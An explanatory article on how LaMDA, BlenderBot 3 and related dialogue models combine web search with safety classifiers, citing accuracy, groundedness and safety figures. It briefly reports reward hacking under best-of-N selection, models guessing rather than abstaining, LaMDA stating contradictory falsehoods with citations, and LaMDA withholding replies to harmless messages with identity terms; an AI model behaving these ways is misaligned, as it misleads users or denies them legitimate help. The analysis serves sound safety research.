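# Search and classifier guidance in dialogue models: effects on factual accuracy and safety

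## How search and classifiers act on a reply

A dialogue model is a language model (a program trained to predict text) that writes the next turn of a conversation. Such models sometimes make false statements or write abusive or dangerous text. Developers usually address false statements with search and harmful text with a classifier. Retrieval augmentation means fetching text from a search engine or document store and placing it in the model's input before or while it writes a reply. A classifier is a model that takes a piece of text and returns a score for a label such as "unsafe". Classifier guidance is any use of such scores to decide which words, passages or whole replies a model produces. Google's LaMDA, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and Director, and DeepMind's Sparrow, all from 2022, use search and classifiers in different arrangements.

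### One token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation x and the tokens written so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A separate procedure picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of the steps:

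p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys several ways to pick each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token and can get stuck repeating itself. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, which gives more variety but occasionally produces an incoherent choice. A setting called temperature divides every logit by τ before the logits are converted to probabilities. When τ is near 0 the result is greedy decoding, at 1 it is plain sampling, and above 1 unlikely tokens become more probable.

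Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, "Canberra". Plain sampling produces "Sydney" one time in five, and the sentence reads just as fluently. This randomness also lets a developer run one prompt many times and collect different candidate replies. The base version of LaMDA draws 16 per prompt (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022).

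### Where falsehood and abuse come from

Nothing in that loop consults the world. One might still hope that clean training text would give clean output, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove otherwise for models fresh from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to match a large body of text. Their argument turns writing into sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, and let the model sort them: whatever it gives a probability above 1/|E| counts as valid, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Call the share it sorts wrongly err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid"). The share of errors in the model's own output then satisfies

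err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the strings above the threshold. Both corrections tend to be small for questions like birthdays, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the ordinary pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. So a model that misclassifies 10% of such statements should produce errors in nearly 20% or more of its output.

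Models seldom make spelling errors because spelling follows patterns. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, the expected error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the training text. When Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

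If no pattern in the text separates the true birthday from the 364 false ones, a classifier trained on the same text can't learn to tell them apart either. It may still detect that the model is unsure, since *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models estimate their own correctness reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. The date itself has to come from an outside source, which is the reason to use search.

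Later training doesn't reliably stop models from guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. They propose announcing a penalty of t/(1−t) points for wrong answers. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

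Researchers disagree about whether false statements are inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* reports a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can match the truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could look up a fixed set of questions and say "I don't know" to all others. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as a failure, while Kalai and colleagues allow the program to abstain.

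Models produce abusive text because their training text contains it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, to rate GPT-2's training text and an open imitation of that collection. It rated 4.3% of the documents in the first and 2.1% in the second as toxic. They then gave five models the opening halves of sentences from the web and sampled 25 short continuations of each. The chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic ranged from 0.82 to 0.90 with toxic openings, and from 0.44 to 0.60 with harmless ones. These were raw models from 2020 or earlier, so the results are little guide to how often a current assistant turns abusive, but they do show the tendency that later safeguards have to counter. Dialogue models can also imitate abuse from the conversation itself. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues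 (2022) note that their unguided dialogue model tended to answer toxic messages in the same tone.

### The four decisions in a search

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey, describes the technique as conditioning the model's output on outside evidence fetched when it answers. The fetched text is added to the input x, and the token loop runs as before with different probabilities. With a passage about Canberra in the input, "Sydney" becomes a much less likely next token. Four decisions, made by either the model or the software around it, determine how well the technique works.

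One choice is whether to search at all. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, about half of which had no answer (such as who won the 2030 World Cup). Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but on the others it lowered the share of correct abstentions from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. The pattern also appeared within a single model. As o4-mini searched more, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches while its abstentions kept getting worse.

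The system must next decide what to search for. The simplest systems send the user's words as one literal query. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the framing of the query, which controls what the search returns, matters more than the size of the model. Choosing a query is harder in a conversation than for a single question, because a message such as "And how old is she?" contains no name to look up.

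The next step is to choose which text to keep. A fixed rule such as "the top five results" may drop a passage the answer needs or keep four copies of the same paragraph. *From Ranking to Selection* (2025) treats the task as finding the smallest set of passages that is enough to answer the question. A language model trained for this outputs the passages' numbers one by one, taking its earlier choices into account.

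A system can tell the model to answer only from the retrieved passages or offer them as help. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorted questions by whether the retrieved text contained enough information to answer them. When it didn't, every model tested still answered many questions wrongly when it should have abstained. Even when the text was sufficient, wrong answers usually outnumbered abstentions. But the models also answered many questions correctly without sufficient text, so requiring them to answer only from the passages would prevent some correct answers as well as wrong ones.

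### The five places for a classifier

A classifier can act on the user's message, each next token, a retrieved passage, or finished candidate replies, or it can provide a reward during training.

A guard classifier (one that can block what it checks) that is applied to the user's message runs before the model writes anything. It can block a request whose wording is clearly harmful, which saves the computation needed to generate a reply, but it cannot detect harm that first appears in the reply. The harmless openings that Gehman and colleagues used would pass any sensible input check, yet roughly half of them led to at least one toxic continuation. A classifier that receives only the message also doesn't check the text that the search later adds to the input.

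Token-level guidance adjusts probabilities at each step of generation, favouring tokens that a classifier expects to keep the reply acceptable. It can steer a sentence away from an insult halfway through, and so produce replies that plain sampling rarely would. However, Welleck and colleagues point out that it picks each token without knowing the later ones. The classifier has to score fragments such as "People used to say that immigrants", which may lead to a slur or to its rebuttal. The method also needs access to next-token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, an early version called PPLM, which uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state, cut the chance of at least one toxic continuation after a toxic opening from 0.88 to 0.49. This may overstate the improvement, since they drew only 10 continuations per opening for PPLM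 and 25 for the unguided model. PPLM also took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 for the unguided model.

A classifier that scores passages can drop abuse, spam or irrelevant text before the model receives it. It can't supply a good passage that the search failed to find, or control what the model does with the passages that get through. It may also remove useful passages. Xie and colleagues found that models abstain more often when the results include negative evidence, or signs that the question has no answer. A classifier trained to keep whatever looks like an answer would probably discard those passages.

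In filtering and reranking, the classifier judges complete replies. The model writes several, and the system discards those that score below a threshold and chooses the best of the rest. This only helps if at least one candidate is good, a limit that Arora and colleagues also raise. If each draft has a chance p of being acceptable, then N independent drafts are all bad with probability (1 − p)^N. With 16 drafts and p = 0.5, that almost never happens. With p = 0.05, which is about where a hostile conversation might push the model, it happens 44% of the time. The chance is higher when drafts resemble each other, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the candidates in such sets often differ by just a word or two.

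Drawing more drafts looks like the remedy, but it brings a problem of its own. In best-of-N sampling, a reward model (trained on human judgements to score replies) picks the highest-scoring of N drafts. The more drafts there are, the likelier it is that one of them scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, which is what researchers call reward hacking. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, saw this on school mathematics problems, where accuracy rose with N at first and later fell while the reward score went up. They also prove a limit for every selection method, however many drafts it inspects. In the worst case, the chosen reply falls short of the desired one by at least

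¼ · √(C · ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error and C measures how rarely the dialogue model writes the replies one wants. For a reply that it writes once in a hundred attempts, C is 100, and the shortfall is at least 2.5 times ε.

Block has since defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The paper proves that the method, when well tuned, is optimal under mild conditions if judged by win-rate, which is how often its reply beats a rival in a pairwise comparison. Win-rate is a fair standard for general quality, but the result gives little assurance about safety because win-rate counts a slightly clumsy reply and a dangerous one as the same loss.

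The last option is to use the score in training, so that high-scoring replies become more probable in the model itself. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the ideal result is a new model q with

q(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward and β sets how closely the new model stays to the old one. Bad replies become rarer, and no extra computation is necessary at reply time. But the exponential is never zero: a reply that the original model could write remains possible, and if training is the only safeguard, nothing is there to block it. The reward also carries over the tastes of the people who supplied the judgements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds a preference for answers that agree with them. A reward of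 that kind can make a model more pleasant and less truthful at once.

### Grounded, accurate, safe

Groundedness is the share of replies whose claims are supported by a known source, counting only replies that make claims about the world. Factual accuracy is whether the claims are true, regardless of the source cited. Safety concerns the harm a reply might do, and Thoppilan and colleagues measure it separately from groundedness.

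An invented conversation shows that a reply can be grounded in a source, accurate or safe without being all three. A user asks how long the footbridge in her town is. The assistant finds the town's website and replies that it is 300 metres long. This reply is grounded but false, because builders extended the bridge last month and the website still gives the old length. She says that it looked longer. The assistant now writes that the bridge is 340 metres long, which happens to be right but is ungrounded, because no source gives that figure yet. She asks whether people jump from it into the river. The assistant correctly cites a local newspaper for the fact that teenagers do so every summer, and encourages her to try. This reply is grounded and accurate but unsafe, because the jump could kill her. If the assistant had instead told her that the river is dry in summer and advised her to stay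 off the railing, the advice would have been safe, but the reason for it would have been false and unsupported.

Search mainly affects groundedness, and it improves accuracy only to the extent that the sources are correct. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that grounding doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it lets users check the source. The groundedness measure excludes replies that make no claims, such as "That's a great idea", so a model can score better by making fewer claims.

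### False positives and false negatives

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags harmless text and a false negative when it passes harmful text. Raising the score at which it flags text produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. Because most text is harmless, even a good classifier can flag more harmless text than harmful text. For example, if 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will stop 180 harmful replies and miss 20. It will also flag 490 harmless replies, which make up 73% of everything it flags.

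The effect of a classifier error depends on what the classifier is checking. If it wrongly flags the user's message, the system refuses a harmless request, which is an over-refusal. If it wrongly flags one of 16 draft replies, the user may not notice, because another draft takes its place. Errors also affect some users more than others. Gehman and colleagues cite findings that toxicity detectors overrate the toxicity of sentences such as "I'm a gay man" and of text in African American English, partly because they rely on individual words. They warn that this reliance also lets subtler abuse through.

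Researchers often use a classifier to measure safety as well as to enforce it, so its errors affect the results. Gehman and colleagues found that Perspective API matched their own judgements on 88% of a sample of documents written by people, but on only 80% of a sample written by GPT-2.

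## LaMDA: filter the drafts, then check the facts

Google published the design of LaMDA (Language Models for Dialog Applications) in January 2022. The largest version has 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. LaMDA uses classifiers to choose among finished drafts. It searches only after it has a draft to check, whereas BlenderBot 3 searches before it drafts. Thoppilan and colleagues say this order let them train the model to use sources without losing the safety and quality gains from earlier training.

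### One model writes and rates

In LaMDA, the network that writes the drafts also rates them, whereas a separate filter model would have to read the conversation and the draft from the beginning. Each training example for rating contains a conversation, a reply, the name of an attribute and a score of 1 or 0. If someone asks "What's up?" and the reply is "not much", the example might end with "sensible 1" or "interesting 0". This part of the training counts only errors in predicting the score, so the model learns from these examples to judge replies rather than write them.

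To rate a new draft, the system adds the attribute's name after it and takes the probability that the model assigns to the desired score. P(safe), for instance, is the probability of a 0 after the word "unsafe". The model has already processed the conversation and the draft while writing, so each rating requires only a few more tokens. But because the same model writes and rates the drafts, an error in what it has learned can lead it both to write a bad sentence and to rate that sentence highly.

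The system drops every draft whose safety score is below a threshold and ranks the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict what came before. A specific one couldn't be used in dozens of other conversations, and an interesting one is witty, unexpected or insightful. Suppose a user says that she is bored at home tonight and asks for ideas. The model writes three drafts, and the threshold for P(safe) is 0.8 (all the numbers here are invented):

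| Draft | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "See how many flaming shots you can drink by midnight." | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 4.45 |
| "Learn a card trick and fool a friend with it tomorrow." | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| "That's a shame." | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 3.16 |

The first draft would rank highest on quality, but the filter removes it before the ranking, so the user gets the card trick. If sensibleness were the only criterion, she would get "That's a shame." Thoppilan and colleagues cite a trivial program that scores 70% on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok".

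Once a draft has passed the filter, its safety score no longer affects its ranking, so 0.81 is as good as 0.99. The ranking has no minimum score, so if all the remaining drafts are poor, the system sends the best of them. Thoppilan and colleagues chose the triple weight because it worked well on all their measures. They don't report the safety threshold, though they suggest different applications could set different ones.

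### The research loop

The second half of the system checks a draft's claims using a toolset of a calculator, a translator and a search system. Each query goes to all three, and the software joins their results into one list. A tool that can't parse the query returns nothing.

The model receives the conversation and the draft, and writes a line that begins with "TS" (for toolset) or "User". The software sends the rest of a "TS" line to the tools as a query, while the rest of a "User" line is the reply. For example, when the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31, the model writes "TS, Rafael Nadal's age", and the search system returns "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35". The model then receives the conversation, the draft, the query and this snippet, and writes "User, He is 35 years old right now". The model can keep writing queries until it writes a "User" line, so the software sets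 a maximum number of queries to prevent an endless loop.

Thoppilan and colleagues give a longer example, in which that maximum was four. One of them asked LaMDA about the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne, an Australian artist. The draft praised her work and added that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That is unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model searched for "Miró and Gascoigne" and received a snippet from a gallery's website about how late in life she began to exhibit. It then repeated the query and received the next result, about her practice of ikebana, Japanese flower arrangement, before she took up sculpture. The final reply left out Miró, included the flower arranging, and linked to the gallery's page.

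Neither snippet has information on whether Gascoigne influenced Miró. The model found no support for the claim and replaced it with a supported one. This does no harm in small talk, since the user never asked about Miró, but it matters more when the replaced claim was the answer to the user's question.

*RARR* (Gao, Dai et al., 2022) tested LaMDA's research loop on ready-made drafts. Human raters judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each sentence and whether the new version kept the draft's intent. When the drafts were LaMDA's own answers to the last question in a conversation, the loop raised the share of supported sentences from 16.0% to 27.1%, but fully kept the intent in only 21.3% of cases. When the drafts were answers to factual questions by PaLM, another Google model, support rose from 18.3% to 30.4% and the loop kept the intent in 26% of cases. One PaLM draft named the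 judge who headed an Indian pay commission and gave the dates of its work. The loop turned it into a remark about the minimum salary.

Gao and colleagues point out that the comparison puts LaMDA at a disadvantage, because Google never trained it to preserve a draft. For texts from outside a conversation, they also had to invent an opening message from the user, "Tell me something interesting", which may have encouraged the model to change the subject. Their own system, RARR, edits a draft only after a separate step has found a conflict between the draft and the evidence. It preserved the draft's intent at least 90% of the time, but on the factual answers it raised support by only 8 percentage points, against 12 for LaMDA, which was free to replace a claim with one that was easier to support.

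### Does anything check the rewritten reply for safety?

Thoppilan and colleagues do not say whether the safety classifier scores the reply again after the research loop. In their introduction, they describe filtering for safety, then grounding in outside sources, then re-ranking for quality. On that account, text from the open web can enter the reply after the only safety check. A second check would have required only a few tokens, so Google may well have run one without reporting it.

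A later Google product uses search before the safety check. Google tested its chatbot Bard on a lightweight version of LaMDA, according to Android Police, and later renamed the chatbot Gemini. Google's *An overview of the Gemini app*, last updated in July 2024, describes a model that drafts several replies using search. A safety classifier then checks each draft, including what the search contributed, and the system ranks those that pass. Google gives no figures for the effect of the change, and it lists both false positives and false negatives among Gemini's known limitations.

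### The labels and the tests

All the human-labelled data came to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. For safety, people held about 8,000 short conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive subjects, and others tried to provoke unsafe replies. Three crowdworkers then judged each reply against rules covering harm (such as dangerous advice), unfair treatment of groups (such as slurs and stereotypes), and misinformation or opinions likely to cause strong disagreement. A reply counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation.

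Of the 48,348 labelled replies, 41,810 were safe. Among the unsafe ones, 5,570 were labelled as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, and some had more than one label. The classifier therefore had few examples of dangerous misinformation to learn from.

For quality, Thoppilan and colleagues collected 6,400 longer conversations and had five crowdworkers rate each reply. They give the total as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller number is about half the larger, so it may include only the model's turns.

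To create data for the research loop, crowdworkers checked the model's statements with the same toolset, through the same plain-text interface, and rewrote whatever the sources didn't support. The model could then learn to imitate their queries and corrections from 40,000 turns of conversation. Another 9,000 turns had labels that marked a query or rewrite as correct or incorrect. Crowdworkers skipped claims about the model's made-up persona, such as "I baked three cakes last week", and common knowledge, which meant any claim that three of them already knew to be true.

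The safety test used 1,458 turns held back from the provocative conversations. For groundedness, the model replied to 784 turns from Wizard of Wikipedia, an existing collection of conversations about encyclopedia topics, and three crowdworkers looked up the claims in each reply. Thoppilan and colleagues deliberately made both tests especially difficult, so the scores don't show how often LaMDA would fail in ordinary use. The safety test applies the same rules as the training labels, so a high score means that the model follows those rules, whether or not the rules are good.

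### What each stage added

Thoppilan and colleagues tested the 137-billion-parameter model after pretraining, after training for quality and safety, and after training to use search. Informativeness, in the last column, is the share of all replies that make a supported claim about the world. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Safety | Groundedness | Sensibleness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
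| Pretrained only | 88.0 | 57.9 | 80.2 | 41.3 |
| With quality and safety training | 94.6 | 67.9 | 92.8 | 50.5 |
| With search as well (the full LaMDA) | 95.2 | 73.2 | 92.3 | 62.3 |

Quality and safety training cut unsafe replies from 12% to 5.4%. Adding search cut them by another 0.6 points, or about nine replies out of 1,458, which could easily be chance. It is only mildly reassuring that text from the web didn't lower the safety score, because the test consists of provocations such as "How do I poison my girlfriend?", and few of these would lead the model to look up a fact and repeat it.

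Groundedness rose by 15.3 points, 10 of them before the model could search. Thoppilan and colleagues don't explain this. Part of the reason may be that they told quality raters to mark a reply as not sensible if anything in it seemed "factually wrong". The sensibleness score has three times the weight of the others in the ranking, so it probably ranked drafts lower if they had errors that an ordinary person would notice. It couldn't have done much about errors like the one about Miró, which most raters would have missed.

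The table doesn't show how much of LaMDA's 6.6-point gain in safety came from the filter, although the paper's abstract credits filtering with a promising improvement. Google made two other changes at the same stage. The pretrained model had picked its reply by probability and length, while the new one ranked drafts by quality. Google also used the classifiers to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of pretraining dialogue, and trained the generator further on those. The gain could therefore come from a filter that catches bad drafts, or from a generator that writes fewer of them. Separating the two effects would require testing the retrained generator without the filter and the original generator with it, and the table includes neither test.

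If the gain comes mainly from the filter, anyone who runs the generator without the filter loses most of the protection. If it comes mainly from the retrained generator, the filter may do little except wrongly reject some drafts.

The search figures have a similar weakness. The last stage gave the model tools, but also trained it on 40,000 turns in which people had carefully rewritten its claims. Some of the 5.3 points could come from imitating those people's caution rather than from search. A run in which the tools returned nothing would have separated the two effects.

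Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the world that a source supports, while informativeness is the share of all replies that make such supported claims. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make any claim about the world, which was 71% for the pretrained model, 74% after quality and safety training, and 85% with search. The groundedness gains therefore didn't come from making fewer claims. Subtracting informativeness from this share gives the share of all replies that make an unsupported claim, which fell from 30% to 24% after quality and safety training, and to 23% with search. Search led LaMDA to state many more supported facts, but it hardly reduced how often a user would see an unsupported claim.

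Model size mattered much more for groundedness than for safety. After fine-tuning, the smallest LaMDA, with 2 billion parameters, scored 93.8% on safety, compared with 88% for the 137-billion-parameter model before fine-tuning. But its groundedness was only 53.0% with search, below the large model's 57.9% without it. A small model can learn to avoid insults from a few thousand examples, but writing a useful query and judging what a snippet implies for the draft apparently require a more capable model.

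A separate experiment came closer to measuring accuracy. LaMDA played Mount Everest and was supposed to teach facts about the mountain, while crowdworkers talked with it and looked up its claims. They rated 65% of its replies as both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model in the same role. About 30% of LaMDA's replies still contained claims that the crowdworkers couldn't trace to a known source.

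### Errors that got through

Filtering and fact-checking could work well together. In one printed conversation, LaMDA looked up the price of Ford shares and gave it correctly. The user then asked whether to buy, and LaMDA refused to give financial advice, even after he demanded it several more times.

Thoppilan and colleagues also print conversations that went wrong. In one, a user asked when Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space, had landed on the moon. LaMDA replied, with a link, that there was no evidence he ever had, and repeated this when asked again. The user then asked what the point of going to space was, and LaMDA mentioned that people can collect things there. When the user asked what Gagarin had collected, LaMDA answered that he had brought back rock samples from the moon. It gave this reply even though the sensibleness rating should penalise replies that contradict earlier ones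 and the research loop should replace claims without a source.

In another conversation, about the fashion designer Alexander McQueen, LaMDA recommended the film *The Queen* and described it as a display of his designs. The film is about Elizabeth II. The similar names may have caused the error, which a single search for the title would have exposed.

LaMDA had trouble with arithmetic in word problems. It correctly added 1,736,271 and 284,617,183, but when a user said he had 184,624 apples and gave 18,371 to Ben, it answered that the user had 164,292 left instead of 166,253. When the user rephrased the question, it answered that he had 6 apples and cited a page on a homework site. The calculator could have done the subtraction, but the model first had to convert the story into "184624-18371". Thoppilan and colleagues concede that their progress on groundedness is limited to simple factual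 questions.

The homework link also shows that a citation may prove little. LaMDA gave a source for 65% of the claims that needed one. The paper calls this figure "citation accuracy", and it measures whether the reply contains the address of a source. When a user asked how long pickled cucumbers take to ferment, LaMDA replied "a few days to a few hours" and linked to a recipe.

### What one safety score hides

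The safety classifier and the safety test both combine all the rules into one verdict. Instructions for a violent assault and an opinion about a political candidate both count as violations. The score of 95.2% doesn't show which rules the other 4.8% of replies broke, and a developer can't set a stricter threshold for violence than for politics. DeepMind's Sparrow, later in 2022, had separate scores for different rules.

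A combined score can also hide conflicts between the rules. When a user wrote "I am feeling depressed. What should I do?", the pretrained model suggested taking a walk, then talking to a friend, then seeing a psychiatrist. LaMDA suggested a stand-up comedy show, saying it would make the user laugh and forget about feeling depressed. The rules treat medical advice as unsafe, which may have counted against the pretrained model's better reply. Thoppilan and colleagues print the exchange as an example of their safety training, and note that some of LaMDA's replies are still problematic.

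Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the safety rules for American society, and everyone who held the conversations or labelled the replies was in the United States. In the main group of volunteers who held the conversations, 56% of survey respondents were between 25 and 34, and none were 65 or older. The researchers didn't study where the raters disagreed, so it's unclear whether some groups of people found the "safe" replies less safe than others did. Most of the testers who tried to provoke the model found only common problems, so the classifier had few examples of rare, serious ones to learn from.

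LaMDA also made the opposite error when people outside the company tried it in an app called AI Test Kitchen. Google (2022) reported that the model sometimes gave no response because it had difficulty telling harmless messages from hostile ones. A version of the statement in ZDNET's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing* says the problem was triggered by "identity terms", which are words for groups such as a religion or a sexual orientation. Gehman and colleagues describe the same weakness in toxicity detectors. LaMDA's safety score can't detect this error, because giving no response breaks none of the rules.

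## BlenderBot 3: search first, block at the end

Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, seven months after Google published the design of LaMDA. Unlike LaMDA, it searches before it drafts, copies a passage from the results, and bases its reply on that passage. A separate classifier then checks the reply, and if the classifier flags it, the system changes the subject instead. Meta opened the system to the public and later released many of the conversations, which provide evidence of how it worked outside the laboratory.

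### From BlenderBot 2 to SeeKeR

BlenderBot 2 (2021) added web search and a long-term memory to Meta's first BlenderBot. *BlenderBot 2.0*, the project page on Meta's dialogue research platform ParlAI, reports that crowdworkers found factual errors in 9.1% of the first bot's replies and 3.0% of BlenderBot 2's in search mode. The error rate was 6.0% in another mode, where the same model chose between searching, consulting its memory and doing neither. Much of the benefit of search therefore depended on whether the model chose to use it.

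BlenderBot 2 took in several documents at once and wrote its reply directly from them. In *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022) say that the model sometimes mixed facts from different documents into one false statement, and sometimes ignored the documents and wrote something generic. In their system, SeeKeR (Search-engine, Knowledge, Response), one model writes a search query, copies the most relevant text from the results, and then writes a reply with the copied text in its input.

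Crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with each system and rated about 800 replies. All figures are percentages of replies.

| Rating | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 65.1 | 78.5 |
| Knowledgeable | 27.9 | 46.5 |
| Engaging | 83.5 | 90.4 |
| Both knowledgeable and engaging | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Factually incorrect | 4.2 | 3.9 |

SeeKeR used knowledge far more often, and raters didn't find it duller. The drop in factual errors was only about two replies in 800. Some of SeeKeR's advantage may also come from its pretraining data, which included more ordinary web text. When Shuster, Komeili and colleagues gave the first BlenderBot, which couldn't search, the same pretraining, raters found fewer factual errors in its replies too.

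### One message through the modules

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) extends SeeKeR's design with long-term memory and a larger model. The main version has 175 billion parameters and starts from OPT-175B, Meta's previously released language model. Smaller versions have 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. One network performs every step except the search itself, and a code in the input indicates which step it is on.

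Suppose a user who has mentioned her two small children writes, "We're going to the maritime museum in Port Ellis on Monday." The town and the outputs below are invented.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The last message | "do search" |
| Write a query | The conversation | "Port Ellis maritime museum opening hours" |
| Search the web (with the search engine Mojeek) | The query | Several pages |
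| Copy the relevant text | The conversation and the pages | "The museum is closed on Mondays." |
| Decide whether to use the memory | The last message and the stored notes | "access memory" |
| Pick a note | The conversation and the notes | "I have two small children." |
| Write the reply | The conversation, the copied text and the note | "Oh no, it's closed on Mondays! Could you take the kids on Tuesday?" |

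If the model neither searches nor uses its memory, it picks out a name or noun from the conversation and bases its reply on it. In another step, it turns the user's last message into a note for later use.

BlenderBot 3 was trained to copy text from source documents so that it would make up fewer facts. In every training example for the copying step, the correct output is taken word for word from a document. One large dataset had answers that people had phrased in their own words, so the researchers replaced each answer with the most similar sentence from the documents. They dropped the examples in which even that sentence was too different from the original answer, which left 281,658 out of 808,731. A model that copies doesn't need to supply a fact from its own parameters, and the last step only has to fit a short piece of text into the conversation. Users could also click on a reply to see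 the query, the chosen document and the copied text.

Errors can still enter at every step. The model may fail to search, partly because of how it learned when to search. For three of the training datasets, the researchers used a rule of thumb that labelled an example "do search" whenever the conversation contained an entity such as a name. The search may return a page about a different museum, or one that is out of date, in which case even an exact copy would be false. The model may copy the winter opening hours when the user is asking in July. The last step can then distort a correct passage, for example by telling the user that the museum is closed all week. Although training makes copying likely, the copying step still generates text in the ordinary way, so it can produce words that appear in none of the documents.

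An automatic test of SeeKeR gives some idea of which steps matter most. It measures how much a reply overlaps with the sentences a person relied on at the same point in a conversation. The score was 8.3 when SeeKeR did its own searching, 12.7 when it was given the documents the person had used, and 21.6 when given the exact sentences. The final step could not make up for what was lost in finding and selecting text. The measure is harsh, though, because a different sentence might have served the user just as well.

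### The safety layer

After BlenderBot 3 finishes a reply, a separate classifier labels it "safe" or "not safe" in the context of the conversation. Because this check comes last, it covers anything the search contributed. It is unclear from Google's account of LaMDA whether that model's safety check does too.

Meta trained the classifier on three datasets. Wikipedia Toxic Comments consists of comments by Wikipedia users, labeled for personal attacks. For Build-It Break-It Fix-It, crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that an earlier classifier failed to detect. For Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations in which they tried to get chatbots to write something offensive. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) collected this last dataset for *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Adding it to the training data raised F1 on adversarial test conversations from about 61 to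 80.8. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses unsafe messages or flags safe ones.

A list of keywords also flags replies. Separate checks look for signs of self-harm and for medical topics such as Covid, and the bot responds to these with fixed messages. In other cases, the bot changes the subject instead of sending a flagged reply, and it does the same when the system flags the user's own message. In the 2020 version, the software chose the new topic at random from a list of 1,087 that the researchers considered safe. In one test, a user said he went to the park to take people's things when they weren't looking. The model answered "That sounds like a lot of fun" without the classifier, and suggested talking about Cheetos with it.

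This fallback makes false positives more noticeable than they are in LaMDA. When the classifier wrongly flags a user's harmless message, BlenderBot 3 switches to an unrelated topic.

### Why Meta gave up "baked-in" safety

BlenderBot 2 had no separate classifier of this kind. Its developers trained the model to add a warning marker to the end of any reply that might be unsafe, so that software could replace the reply. They called this "baked-in" safety, although ParlAI still recommended adding a safety layer. The 2020 study tested another form of baked-in safety, in which the model learns to change the subject and needs no classifier after training. The researchers ran a classifier over the training conversations, and wherever it flagged a reply or the message before it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject.

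Xu and colleagues saw clear advantages in this approach. A single model is easier to share and needs less computation, and nobody can remove the safeguard just by leaving out the classifier. The last point applies to BlenderBot 3 because Meta let anyone download the two smaller versions, though it gave the largest only to approved researchers.

Shuster, Xu and colleagues nevertheless chose a separate classifier, because it was safer and no less engaging in the 2020 study. In that study, each system wrote the next reply in 180 conversations where people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three people judged each reply. Without safeguards, 55.0% of the first BlenderBot's replies were acceptable. The table gives the percentage for each safeguard.

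| Classifier | Baked into the model | Run separately |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 75.6 | 87.2 |
| With machine-labelled data added | 78.3 | 83.9 |
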